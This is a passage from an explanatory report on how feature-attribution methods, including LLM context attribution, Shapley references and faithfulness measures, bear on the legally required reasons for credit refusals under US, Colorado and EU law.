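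Attention weights require even less extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. The simplest method averages them over all heads, which mixes informative heads with uninformative ones. In the ContextCite experiments, this average came close to ContextCite's accuracy on Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly on Phi-3-mini, so testing it only on Llama-3-8B would not have revealed the problem. Attention weights also have no sign, so they can't separate reasons for a refusal from points in the applicant's favour.

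Most methods also measure only direct links between the input and the answer, although language models often write out their reasoning first. If a model writes "The applicant missed a payment recently" and then "High risk", the answer may depend mostly on the first sentence, and on the letter only through that sentence.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace these indirect links. Their method, CAGE, works in three steps:

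1. Use any attribution method to score how much each sentence or token that the model writes depends on the input and on everything it has already written.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and scale the rest so that they sum to 1 for each sentence or token.
3. Multiply the scores along every path from the input to the answer, and add up the paths.

If *A* is the table of direct influences from the second step, the total influence is $A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$, where *I* is the identity matrix.

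Suppose the model's first sentence depends 90% on the letter's sentence about a missed payment and 10% on its sentence about debt. The verdict depends 80% on the model's first sentence and 20% directly on the letter's sentence about debt. An explanation that counts only direct links would attribute the verdict entirely to the debt. CAGE attributes 72% to the missed payment (0.8 × 0.9) and 28% to the debt (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1).

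In tests on four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, CAGE made several existing methods more faithful, with average gains of up to 40% and a maximum of 134%. It has to run the underlying method once for every sentence or token that the model writes, so a long chain of reasoning takes a lot of compute unless that method needs very little. Walker and Ewetz discard negative influences because multiplying them along paths makes the totals unstable, so the graph cannot show that a steady job weakened the case for refusal. CAGE also assumes that influence passes along the chain in fixed proportions, which simplifies how the model computes its answer.

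### The methods side by side

These results come from different models, texts and tests, so they do not show which method is most accurate overall. Because the studies focus more on faithfulness than on repeatability, the stability column mostly records whether a method has random steps, which is weaker evidence than comparing repeated runs.

| Method | Unit | Access needed | Queries per explanation | Stability evidence | Main failure |
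|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MExGen | Sentences, then phrases or words | Text output is enough | 41 in the 2,000-word example with leave-one-out, about 670 with C-LIME | Leave-one-out and L-SHAP test fixed combinations; C-LIME uses a sample | Discards large units whose contents cancel |
| Hierarchical perturbation | Regions that shrink at each step | A numerical output | Depends on how much of the input matters | No random steps | Misses joint effects of separate parts |
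| ContextCite | Sentences; words need more queries | Probability of the original answer | 32 to 256 in tests | Random versions; spare queries can check the fit | Underrates repeated information |
| Bandit sampling | Sentences | Probability of the original answer | 20 to 60 in the main tests | Random draws guide every query | Can neglect an important sentence after a bad start |
| SPEX | Words or sentences, and their combinations | A numerical output | About 38,000 for 1,000 units | Partly random queries; the code corrects for some noise | Misses effects spread over many combinations |
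| ProxySPEX | Words or sentences, and their combinations | A numerical output | About a tenth of SPEX's | Depends on the sampled inputs | Can miss combinations whose parts have no effect alone |
| TextGenSHAP | Documents, then sentences, then words | Control over text generation | Depends on the number of samples | Sampling error remains | Discards large units whose contents cancel |
| TokenShapley | Tokens | Numerical representations of the text | None on altered inputs | Exact for the stand-in model | Credits only tokens that reappear in the answer |
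| AT2 | Tokens or sentences | Attention weights | None, after training worth about 64,000 | No random steps after training | Uses the same coefficients for every text |
| Energy-based interpreter | Sentences | Examples of prompts and answers | None after training | No random steps after training | Can mistake correlation for influence |
| Gradients | Tokens | Model weights | One backward pass | No random steps | Measure tiny changes, not removal |
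| Average attention | Tokens | Attention weights | None | No random steps, but accuracy varies greatly between models | Mixes informative and uninformative heads |
| CAGE | Tokens or sentences | Same as the underlying method | One run of that method per token or sentence written | Same as the underlying method | Ignores negative influence |

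## Would unlimited computation yield one correct explanation?

Suppose a lender could query every version of an application against every reference file it holds. With no sampling noise, every run would give the same scores. But the lender would still have to choose a reference, a rule for removing variables and an explanation method. Each combination gives its own exact scores, and these can point to different main reasons for the same refusal.

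### One applicant, two references

Suppose a model computes a denial score by adding the number of missed payments to a tenth of the debt-to-income ratio in percent. An applicant with three missed payments and a ratio of 50% scores 3 + 5 = 8. Because the model is linear, each variable's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value.

| Reference | Its missed payments | Its debt ratio | Score for missed payments | Score for debt |
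|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all applicants | 2 | 30% | +1 | +2 |
| Average of approved applicants | 0 | 25% | +3 | +2.5 |

The main reason is debt if the lender compares the applicant with everyone who applied, and missed payments if it compares the applicant with the people it approved. Neither row contains an error. The scores add up to 3 and 5.5, which are the applicant's exact distances from the two references.

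Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not determine which reference to use. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proves a separate uniqueness theorem for scores computed against a single fixed reference, but the user still has to supply that reference.

They also suggest that a lender could pick a reference that matches a refused applicant on everything the applicant can't change, such as age, since the applicant may only want to hear about things they can change. Age then scores exactly 0, because replacing it changes nothing. It would score 0 even if the model penalised age heavily, so this reference would be a poor choice for anyone checking for discrimination.

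### How correlated variables share credit

The removal rule matters when variables carry overlapping information. If the analyst keeps the variables in *S* at the applicant's values $x_S$, the interventional and conditional rules fill in the rest as follows:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[f(x_S,\,x'_{\text{rest}})\bigr]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

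Here $x'$ can be any reference file, while *X* must match the applicant on the variables in *S*.

Suppose half of all applicants have both heavy debt and a second mortgage, and the other half have neither. The model adds 4 points for heavy debt and ignores the mortgage, so its average output is 2. For an applicant who has both, the exact calculations are:

| Variables kept | Interventional output | Conditional output |
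|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Debt only | 4 | 4 |
| Mortgage only | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |
| **Shapley value of debt** | **2** | **1** |
| **Shapley value of mortgage** | **0** | **1** |

Under the conditional rule, the second mortgage gets half the credit even though the model never uses it, because knowing about the mortgage is enough to predict the debt. The interventional rule gives all the credit to debt, but computing it requires querying the model on people with a second mortgage and no heavy debt, who do not exist in this population. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules agree when the variables are independent but generally differ otherwise.

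Which rule is better depends on what the reader wants to know. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared them on linear models and found that interventional scores were the better guide to changing a model's prediction. In a study of gene activity that aimed to discover which variables truly mattered, conditional scores found more of them if the model used only a few variables. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that someone auditing a model for fairness could see a large conditional score for a forbidden variable and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. But an auditor looking for stand-ins for that variable might want to know that it predicts the outcome.

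The conditional rule also has a limit that more computation cannot remove, because a lender has only so many past files. Suppose no other applicant has exactly the same income, debt or value of any other variable. Keeping any one value then leaves only the applicant's own file to average over, so the first variable in each order is given all the credit. Averaged over all possible orders, every variable gets the same score, regardless of the model.

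Sundararajan and Najmi tested the rule on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten variables. The rule also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made every value unique, and all ten scores became identical. Counting patients with similar values as matches reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the values have to be.

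### The disagreement problem

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named a problem that practitioners already knew. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another. Nearly all the interviewees thought the sizes of scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top variables, their order and their signs.

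The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including German Credit. They ran the sampling methods until the scores settled, or with far more samples than usual, so noise is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement they found. In a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. The methods disagreed less on tabular data, though they disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 variables, than on a dataset of criminal defendants, which has seven.

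Some of this disagreement is harmless. Suppose a model adds 2 points for each missed payment and the applicant has none. The gradient for missed payments is 2, because one more would add 2 points. Another method in the study, Gradient × Input, multiplies that gradient by the applicant's value and gets 0, which is the number of points missed payments added to this score. Both results are right because they measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods consistently disagreed, while each agreed strongly with a method that measures something similar.

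Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may vary with granularity. In their image results, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions of each image, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. However, the methods changed along with the units, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule to choose between them, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

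Later studies found the same problem elsewhere. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) used four methods to explain one tree ensemble's prediction for one person, and got four markedly different explanations. They also trained a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) also used SHAP throughout to compare models that made the same predictions, and it traces the differences in their attributions to the type of model.

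The way a lender records a variable can also affect the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced a continuous variable with a few bins. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8% of cases, but in up to 94% of cases the SHAP scores changed substantially while the class stayed the same. Mostly the size of the scores changed, and seldom which variable ranked first, so a notice that lists only the top reasons might stay the same.

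*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree on them. This might make models easier to explain, but it does not show which method was right about the original model. Even when methods agree on each model, their explanations may differ between models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when variables are correlated, no ranking can simultaneously order all of them, reflect each model and stay the same after retraining.

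### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A refused applicant may ask whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods, including SHAP, cannot guarantee answering such a question better than random guessing.

The class consists of methods with two properties, additivity (also called completeness) and linearity. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each variable, each variable must get the score it would have if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input, also has both properties.

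A model with one variable shows the difficulty. Suppose the denial score is 5 at the applicant's income of $40,000 and 3 at the reference income of $60,000. Additivity fixes the score for income at 5 − 3 = 2, whatever the denial scores are between those incomes. In one model, the denial score falls steadily from 5 to 3, so earning $1,000 more would help. In another, it rises to 6 at $45,000 before falling to 3, so earning $1,000 more would hurt. Income scores 2 in both models, so nobody could use that score to tell them apart.

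The theorem generalises this example. Let *a* be the chance of a correct answer that someone who sees only the attribution can guarantee for every model in which more income helps, and let *b* be the same for every model in which it hurts. Then

$$a+b\le 1$$

A coin toss achieves 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The same limit applies to any other pair of behaviours near the applicant, such as "the model responds to income" and "the model ignores income".

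The theorem has two conditions:

- **The variable and the reference.** The variable must be able to vary around its current value, and the reference must include values outside the range that the question is about.
- **The model.** It must come from a class flexible enough to behave in any given way near the applicant and follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and most methods describe those correctly.

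The theorem concerns what users can infer from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues misread it as proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. The theorem is a worst-case result, so SHAP could still point in the right direction for most of the models that lenders train.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested how well explanation methods could be used to predict whether raising or lowering a variable would increase a neural network's output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. They used five tables of data, one of them about credit approvals, and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables but not on others, and no method clearly beat guessing on images.

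Finding the correct answers took little computation. For each variable, the researchers ran the model on 20 copies of the case with slightly different values. Their SHAP scores for the tables used 500 combinations of variables and 100 reference cases, which required up to 50,000 model evaluations per explanation.

They also worked out how many queries such a direct test needs. Suppose the output changes by at most *L* when a variable changes by 1, and the question is whether it moves by at least ε when the variable changes by up to δ. With *n* random queries, the test never gives a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

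$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of variables that can change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten variables. Gradients give a perfect answer if the change is small enough.

So an applicant who wants to know whether $1,000 more would help should ask the lender to run the model with $1,000 more. The theorem doesn't count against using SHAP to explain how the applicant's score differs from the reference score, because SHAP values add up to exactly that difference. But even an exact account of the difference may not help the applicant decide what to do next.

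### Three measures of faithfulness

One way to choose among several explanations is to measure how faithful each one is and keep the best. Researchers have proposed many measures, and three common ones are infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the outcome it predicted, φ the attribution, and *R* the set of units that are most important according to the explanation.

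**Infidelity** measures how badly the attribution predicts the effect of changing the input. The analyst makes a change *I*, compares the predicted drop in the score with the actual drop, and averages the squared error over many changes. Lower is better:

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

**Sufficiency** measures how far the score drops when the analyst keeps only the units in *R*. Lower is better, because a small drop means that these units are nearly enough to produce the outcome by themselves:

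$$\text{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x_{\text{only }R})$$

**Comprehensiveness** measures how far the score drops when the analyst deletes the units in *R* and keeps everything else. Higher is better, because a large drop means that the outcome depended on them:

$$\text{COMP}=s(x)-s(x_{\text{without }R})$$

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four factors that scores 20 when all are present. Removing factor 1 alone lowers the score by 12, factor 2 by 3, factor 3 by 2 and factor 4 by 1. They compare three explanations of the score of 20. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, *R* is each explanation's top two factors.

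| Scores for factors 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The top row contains the leave-one-out scores, so it perfectly predicts how the model's score changes when one factor is removed, which is the only kind of change this version of infidelity tests. But factors 1 and 2 alone produce a model score of only 1, so they are the worst pair on sufficiency (20 − 1 = 19). Factors 3 and 4 are the best pair on comprehensiveness because deleting them leaves only factors 1 and 2.

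The model is ordinary, and adding a factor never lowers its score. All the outputs are exact, so more queries would not change the table. The proof shows that such conflicts are possible, but not how often they occur with real models.

Some researchers have drawn pessimistic conclusions from conflicts like this, and Shanklin and colleagues quote two examples from 2025. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios", and Azzolin and colleagues doubted that faithfulness was "a sensible design goal" for one family of neural networks.

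Shanklin and colleagues reply that the concept of faithfulness is incomplete and that the measures complete it in different ways. A faithful explanation makes an accurate claim about the model, but a list of factors does not specify what the claim is. It could be that the decision depended on these factors (tested by comprehensiveness) or that these factors were enough to produce it (tested by sufficiency). A list of numbers could also be a prediction of what happens when each factor changes (tested by infidelity). Once someone specifies the claim, the model's outputs determine how accurate it is.

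They rewrite eight existing measures in a common form that separates the comparisons a measure makes, the response that counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. Users can then justify each choice by the form of the explanation, the rules that apply to it and the purpose it serves. For example, an applicant checking a file for errors wants to know which entries the refusal depended on, so comprehensiveness suits them better than sufficiency. An auditor who suspects that the listed reasons alone could not have led to a refusal should use sufficiency.

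This explains the conflict well but may not always resolve it. In Shanklin and colleagues' own case study of credit notices, the setting supported one kind of reference but left the treatment of interactions open. Their framework also admits only measures that compare a model's outputs on different inputs, so all eight share one standard of accuracy. Someone who thinks that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal calculations would reject that standard, and Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that this view is possible.

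### When the explainer has a stake in the answer

A developer debugging a model has good reason to choose the most informative explanation, but a bank explaining a refusal may not, because the applicant could use the explanation to challenge the decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that this conflict of interest makes attributions unsuitable for holding the bank to account. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself, and it can defend most of these choices as reasonable.

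In the example with two references, a lender that would rather cite debt than missed payments can do so by comparing the applicant with everyone who applied. A lender that penalises age can remove age from the explanation by using a reference of the same age as the applicant. In an example from Bordt and colleagues with two population groups, switching the reference data from one group to the whole population moves almost all the credit from one variable to another.

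Changing the model is harder to detect. Many explanation methods query the model on unrealistic combinations of values, such as a second mortgage with no debt. A bank can change the explanations by altering the model's output for those combinations, without changing its decision about any real applicant.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and query the model directly, for example to compare approval rates between groups on data the examiner chooses. They call explanations useless once an examiner can do this. That may be right for a regulator, but an individual applicant usually can't query the bank's model, and the explanation may be all they get. Bordt and colleagues also say more research is needed to establish what an examiner can learn from queries alone.

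If a regulator fixed the method and the reference before any decisions were made, the bank could not choose a convenient explanation for each applicant, but it could still choose among equally accurate models. Bordt and colleagues say that anyone unwilling to allow any discretion should require models that people can read directly, though they note that researchers have yet to confirm that explanations of such models are harder to manipulate.

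### What money can buy

With enough computation, a lender can remove sampling error, score smaller units and use its whole reference dataset. It can also test whether its choice of reference and removal rule changes the explanation. If missed payments rank first under every reasonable combination, the lender can give them as the main reason without deciding which combination is best.

If they don't, as in the example with two references, more computation will only confirm both answers. The lender has to decide whether to explain why the applicant is riskier than the average applicant or why they fell short of the people it approved. Calculation can't settle that choice, but the lender can make it before seeing the scores and disclose it with them.

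More money can also pay for scores on smaller units, but the applicant's use for the explanation determines whether they need a score for each debt, for the sentence that lists the debts, or for debt as a whole.

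## What must a legal statement of reasons contain?

A refused applicant may want to correct an error in their file, improve their chances next time or challenge the decision, and no single explanation is best for all three. US credit law requires lenders to name the main factors behind a refusal. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require companies to describe the part an automated tool played in a decision. People in the EU can ask how an automated system used their data to reach a result. A lender that meets one of these duties may still not meet another.

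### Principal reasons under US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. It also requires lenders to give reasons for an "adverse action", such as refusing an application, closing an account, or worsening one customer's terms without doing the same to nearly all similar accounts. The lender must send the applicant an adverse action notice that either states the specific reasons or explains how to get them.

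The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main federal regulator of consumer credit. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives two purposes for these notices. They help prevent and expose discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and they help applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes.

Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and official comments explain how to apply them. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. For larger business borrowers, the limit is "a reasonable time". The duty can arise before a formal application. If a customer asks whether they would qualify for a mortgage, and the lender checks their record and says it would not approve one because of a past bankruptcy, the lender has refused an application and must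 give the customer a notice.

The notice must disclose the "principal reasons" for the decision, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In the terms used for attributions, the reasons have to be faithful, and it isn't enough for them to be plausible. Three rules in the comments make this stricter:

- If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons may relate only to factors that the system scored.
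- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it baffling. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile".
- The lender may not substitute a convenient reason. If an application lacked some information but the lender had enough to decide, it cannot give "incomplete application" as the reason for refusing.

The first two rules limit which attributions a lender can safely use. A lender that used the conditional removal rule might cite a factor that its system never scored, such as the second mortgage in the earlier example. A lender that compared an applicant only with people of the same age could leave out age even when age was a principal reason.

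The comments are lenient in other ways. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant can probably guess the direction in that case, but can't tell from "age of automobile" whether the car was too old or too new. Under the same rule, the lender does not have to say whether a slightly higher income would have helped.

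The comments set no fixed number of reasons. According to them, more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant", but this is advice, so a lender with six factors of nearly equal weight could list all six. The comments also do not require the lender to rank its reasons, so a notice that lists the top two factors is equally accurate if sampling noise swaps their order between runs. The noise matters when it changes which factors are listed.

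### How specific is specific enough?

The comments call the unit of explanation a "factor" but never define its size. Their examples, such as length of residence and delinquent credit obligations, are each about the size of one variable in a credit model.

The rules limit how broad a reason can be. A lender that refuses someone because of late payments in a credit report has to cite the late payments, not just say that it used a credit report. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons for lenders to tick. According to the comments on those forms, ticking the closest reason does not satisfy the law if the lender actually used a different factor. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", although the form has "insufficient credit references".

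This example partly answers the question of granularity, because it shows that a reason should be no broader than the factor the lender scored. Suppose a model has separate variables for card debt, car loans and student loans, and only the car loan counted against the applicant. "Debt" would then be too broad, just as "credit references" is. If all three counted against the applicant, "debt" might be an accurate summary, but it is unclear from the comments whether it would be specific enough.

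The CFPB tried to answer such questions for complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements addressed to the agencies that enforce consumer credit law. Circular 2022-03 affirmed that lenders owe the same reasons however complex their model is, even if they do not understand it well enough to supply them. Circular 2023-03 then considered how specific the reasons must be, and gave two examples:

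- **Profession.** An algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession. The CFPB thought that "insufficient projected income" would probably fail to meet the lender's obligations, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future income.
- **Shopping.** A lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop or what they buy. "Purchasing history" would probably be insufficient, and the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the type of goods.

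The CFPB argued that specific reasons may matter more because lenders don't have to explain why a factor counted. If the notice only names the factor, the applicant learns almost nothing from a vague name.

The law firm Skadden was more sceptical, and in *CFPB Applies Adverse Action Notification Requirement* (2024) it points out that none of the reasons on the CFPB's own forms is as specific as the location of a business. One of them is that the applicant's history of making payments on time was not satisfactory, and a lender can tick that reason without identifying any particular payment.

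The profession example is easier to defend than the shopping example because it follows from the rule on accuracy. The model scored the applicant's profession, so a notice about projected income names a different factor. In the shopping example, "purchasing history" may accurately describe what the model scored, and the objection is only that it is too broad. Whether a lender has to name the type of shop depends on how much detail the word "specific" requires, and the sample forms suggest that it may not require that much.

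The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The Act, the regulation and the comments still apply, because the circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own. The comments contain no exception for models that are hard to explain. But lenders and applicants no longer have a current statement of the regulator's view on how the rules apply to such models, and the demand for details about shops and goods has lost its clearest official support.

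In April 2026 the CFPB also amended Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, another law firm's summary, lists three changes, which took effect on 21 July 2026:

- The regulation no longer recognises claims that a neutral lending practice is unlawful because of its unequal effects on different groups.
- The ban on discouraging people from applying for credit is narrower.
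- Lenders face new restrictions on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the rule, describes the same three changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. None concerns the statement of reasons, but they may affect how applicants can use one. Suppose a notice reveals that a lender penalises a profession in which most workers belong to one ethnic group. The lender must still disclose the profession if it was a principal reason, but under the amended regulation the practice's unequal effect alone would not make it unlawful.

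The changes may not last. A lawsuit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second one on 29 October, filed in Massachusetts by the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations.

### Two permitted comparisons

An attribution depends on the reference used for comparison, and the comments on Regulation B are unusually explicit about that reference. They describe two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons when a creditor uses a scoring system to refuse an applicant. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average, which can be taken either over applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark or over all applicants.

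These methods can produce different reasons. The earlier applicant's three missed payments and debt ratio of 50% give a denial score of 3 + 5 = 8. In this example, the lender approves anyone with a score of 5 or less.

| Comparison group | Average missed payments | Average debt ratio | Gap from missed payments | Gap from debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 | 30% | 1 | 2 |
| Applicants who barely passed | 1 | 40% | 2 | 1 |

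Debt comes first in one row and missed payments in the other. If the lender lists both factors, the choice of method makes no difference here, but with 30 factors and four places on the notice, it could change which ones appear. Under the comments, the lender may use either method and need not tell the applicant which one it used. The comments suggest that the lender could calculate the averages while developing the system, which would make it harder to choose a convenient reference for each applicant, but this is optional.

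A lender may also use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either method. The comments don't define the phrase, and it is hard to apply. In the example, the two approved methods give different main reasons, so a third method could match one and differ from the other. Both methods also require each factor to have its own score, as in a points table. In a model with interactions, the lender first has to decide how to divide the joint effects among the factors.

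### When the model makes only part of the decision

Many lenders combine a scoring system with human judgment, so the first task is to find out which of them refused the applicant. Under the CFPB's comments, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The scoring system refused the application | The factors that the system scored |
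| The application passed the scoring stage, and a loan officer refused it | The factors that the officer reviewed |
| The score fell in a grey area, and an officer then refused the application | Both stages |
| A rule required automatic refusal, for example after a bankruptcy | The specific factor that triggered the rule |

If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan because of a gap in employment, the notice must cite what the officer reviewed, even if the model also scored employment. An attribution of the model's score, however accurate, would be useless for this notice because the score was not the reason for the refusal.

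The grey-area case is harder for the lender, which must combine factors from an attribution and from a person's judgment in a single list. The same advice about four reasons applies to the combined list. The comments do not explain how to compare the importance of a factor the model scored with that of a factor a person weighed informally.

One notice can also cover several lenders, such as when a broker sends an application to all of them. If the notice gives reasons, it must show which reasons each lender relied on. A lender that has a third party send the notice is not liable for that party's mistakes if the lender supplied accurate information on time and has reasonable procedures to prevent violations.

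### The separate list for credit scores

An applicant may receive a second set of reasons under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). If a lender bases an adverse action on a credit report and uses a credit score, it must disclose that score and the "key factors" that lowered it. The law generally allows up to four factors, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit.

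The principal reasons for a lender's decision can differ from the key factors behind the applicant's credit score. Suppose an applicant has a mediocre credit score because of high card balances, and the lender would accept that score but refuses the loan because the applicant has just changed jobs. The key factor is the card balances, while the principal reason is length of employment. The CFPB states explicitly in its comments that disclosing key factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons under ECOA.

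The FCRA's duty applies to more people. Anyone who takes adverse action because of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers, must send a notice.

It is also stricter about the order of the reasons, which matters when explanations are unstable. The statute defines key factors as the elements that lowered the person's score, "listed in the order of their importance". If sampling noise swaps two factors of similar importance, an ECOA notice that lists both is still right, but a list of key factors is in the wrong order. The definition refers to each factor's effect on the credit score but does not say what to compare the score with, which leaves the choice of reference open.

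### Colorado and the role of the tool

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services, as well as lending. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to decisions made from that day.

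If such a decision goes against someone, the company that used the tool has 30 days to send three things:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the role the tool played in it;
- instructions for requesting more information, including the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data that it used;
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct inaccurate data and to ask a human to review the decision.

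The act does not require the company to give the person its principal reasons. The company can describe the tool's role with a sentence such as "an automated score was the main basis for refusing your application", which doesn't name any factor in the application. However, the act's definition of human review requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the tool's output. A company that offers such a review therefore needs some way to identify those factors, whether or not it tells the applicant what they are.

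The attorney general's office went further in draft rules published on 11 August 2026. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the rules would have required companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and would have rejected generic statements about "internal policies". Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not lawfully use a hiring tool for decisions in Colorado if its supplier could not produce the principal reasons behind an individual result.

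Businesses objected, and the office issued a revised draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions of the revised draft still went beyond the statute. The state had adopted final rules by early December. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they cover decisions about existing loans and set out when a company can decline a request for human review. Because the office revised its rules after August, the first draft's language on principal reasons is evidence of what the attorney general wanted, but it may differ from the final requirement.

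A notice under the federal credit laws also counts as the Colorado notice, but only if it meets Colorado's requirements. A federal notice that lists only "length of employment" would not meet them, because it leaves out the automated tool's influence on the decision. The act lets the lender add a short statement disclosing that influence, with instructions for getting more information.

Companies don't have to reveal trade secrets, but they must tell the person if they withhold information for that reason. They must also keep records for three years, which may include the version of the tool they used. These records could help an investigator recompute an explanation after the lender has retrained its model, but the act does not require companies to keep the explanation method's settings or random seed.

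Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so a refused applicant cannot sue under the act for a poor explanation. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed, unless they violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. Crenshaw also quotes the attorney general's office as planning to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. An explanation that is slightly inaccurate because of sampling noise seems unlikely to be an early target of enforcement.

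A legal challenge by x.AI could still delay the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date and added that California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked how the rating had been produced, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), is now the leading one on what such an explanation must contain.

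The company had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the following:

- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
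- the value that the company assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

The case depended on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person has to ask for the information, and the organisation that controls the data normally has one month to reply. That organisation may not be the one that refused them. In this case it was the credit agency, because it had produced the assessment.

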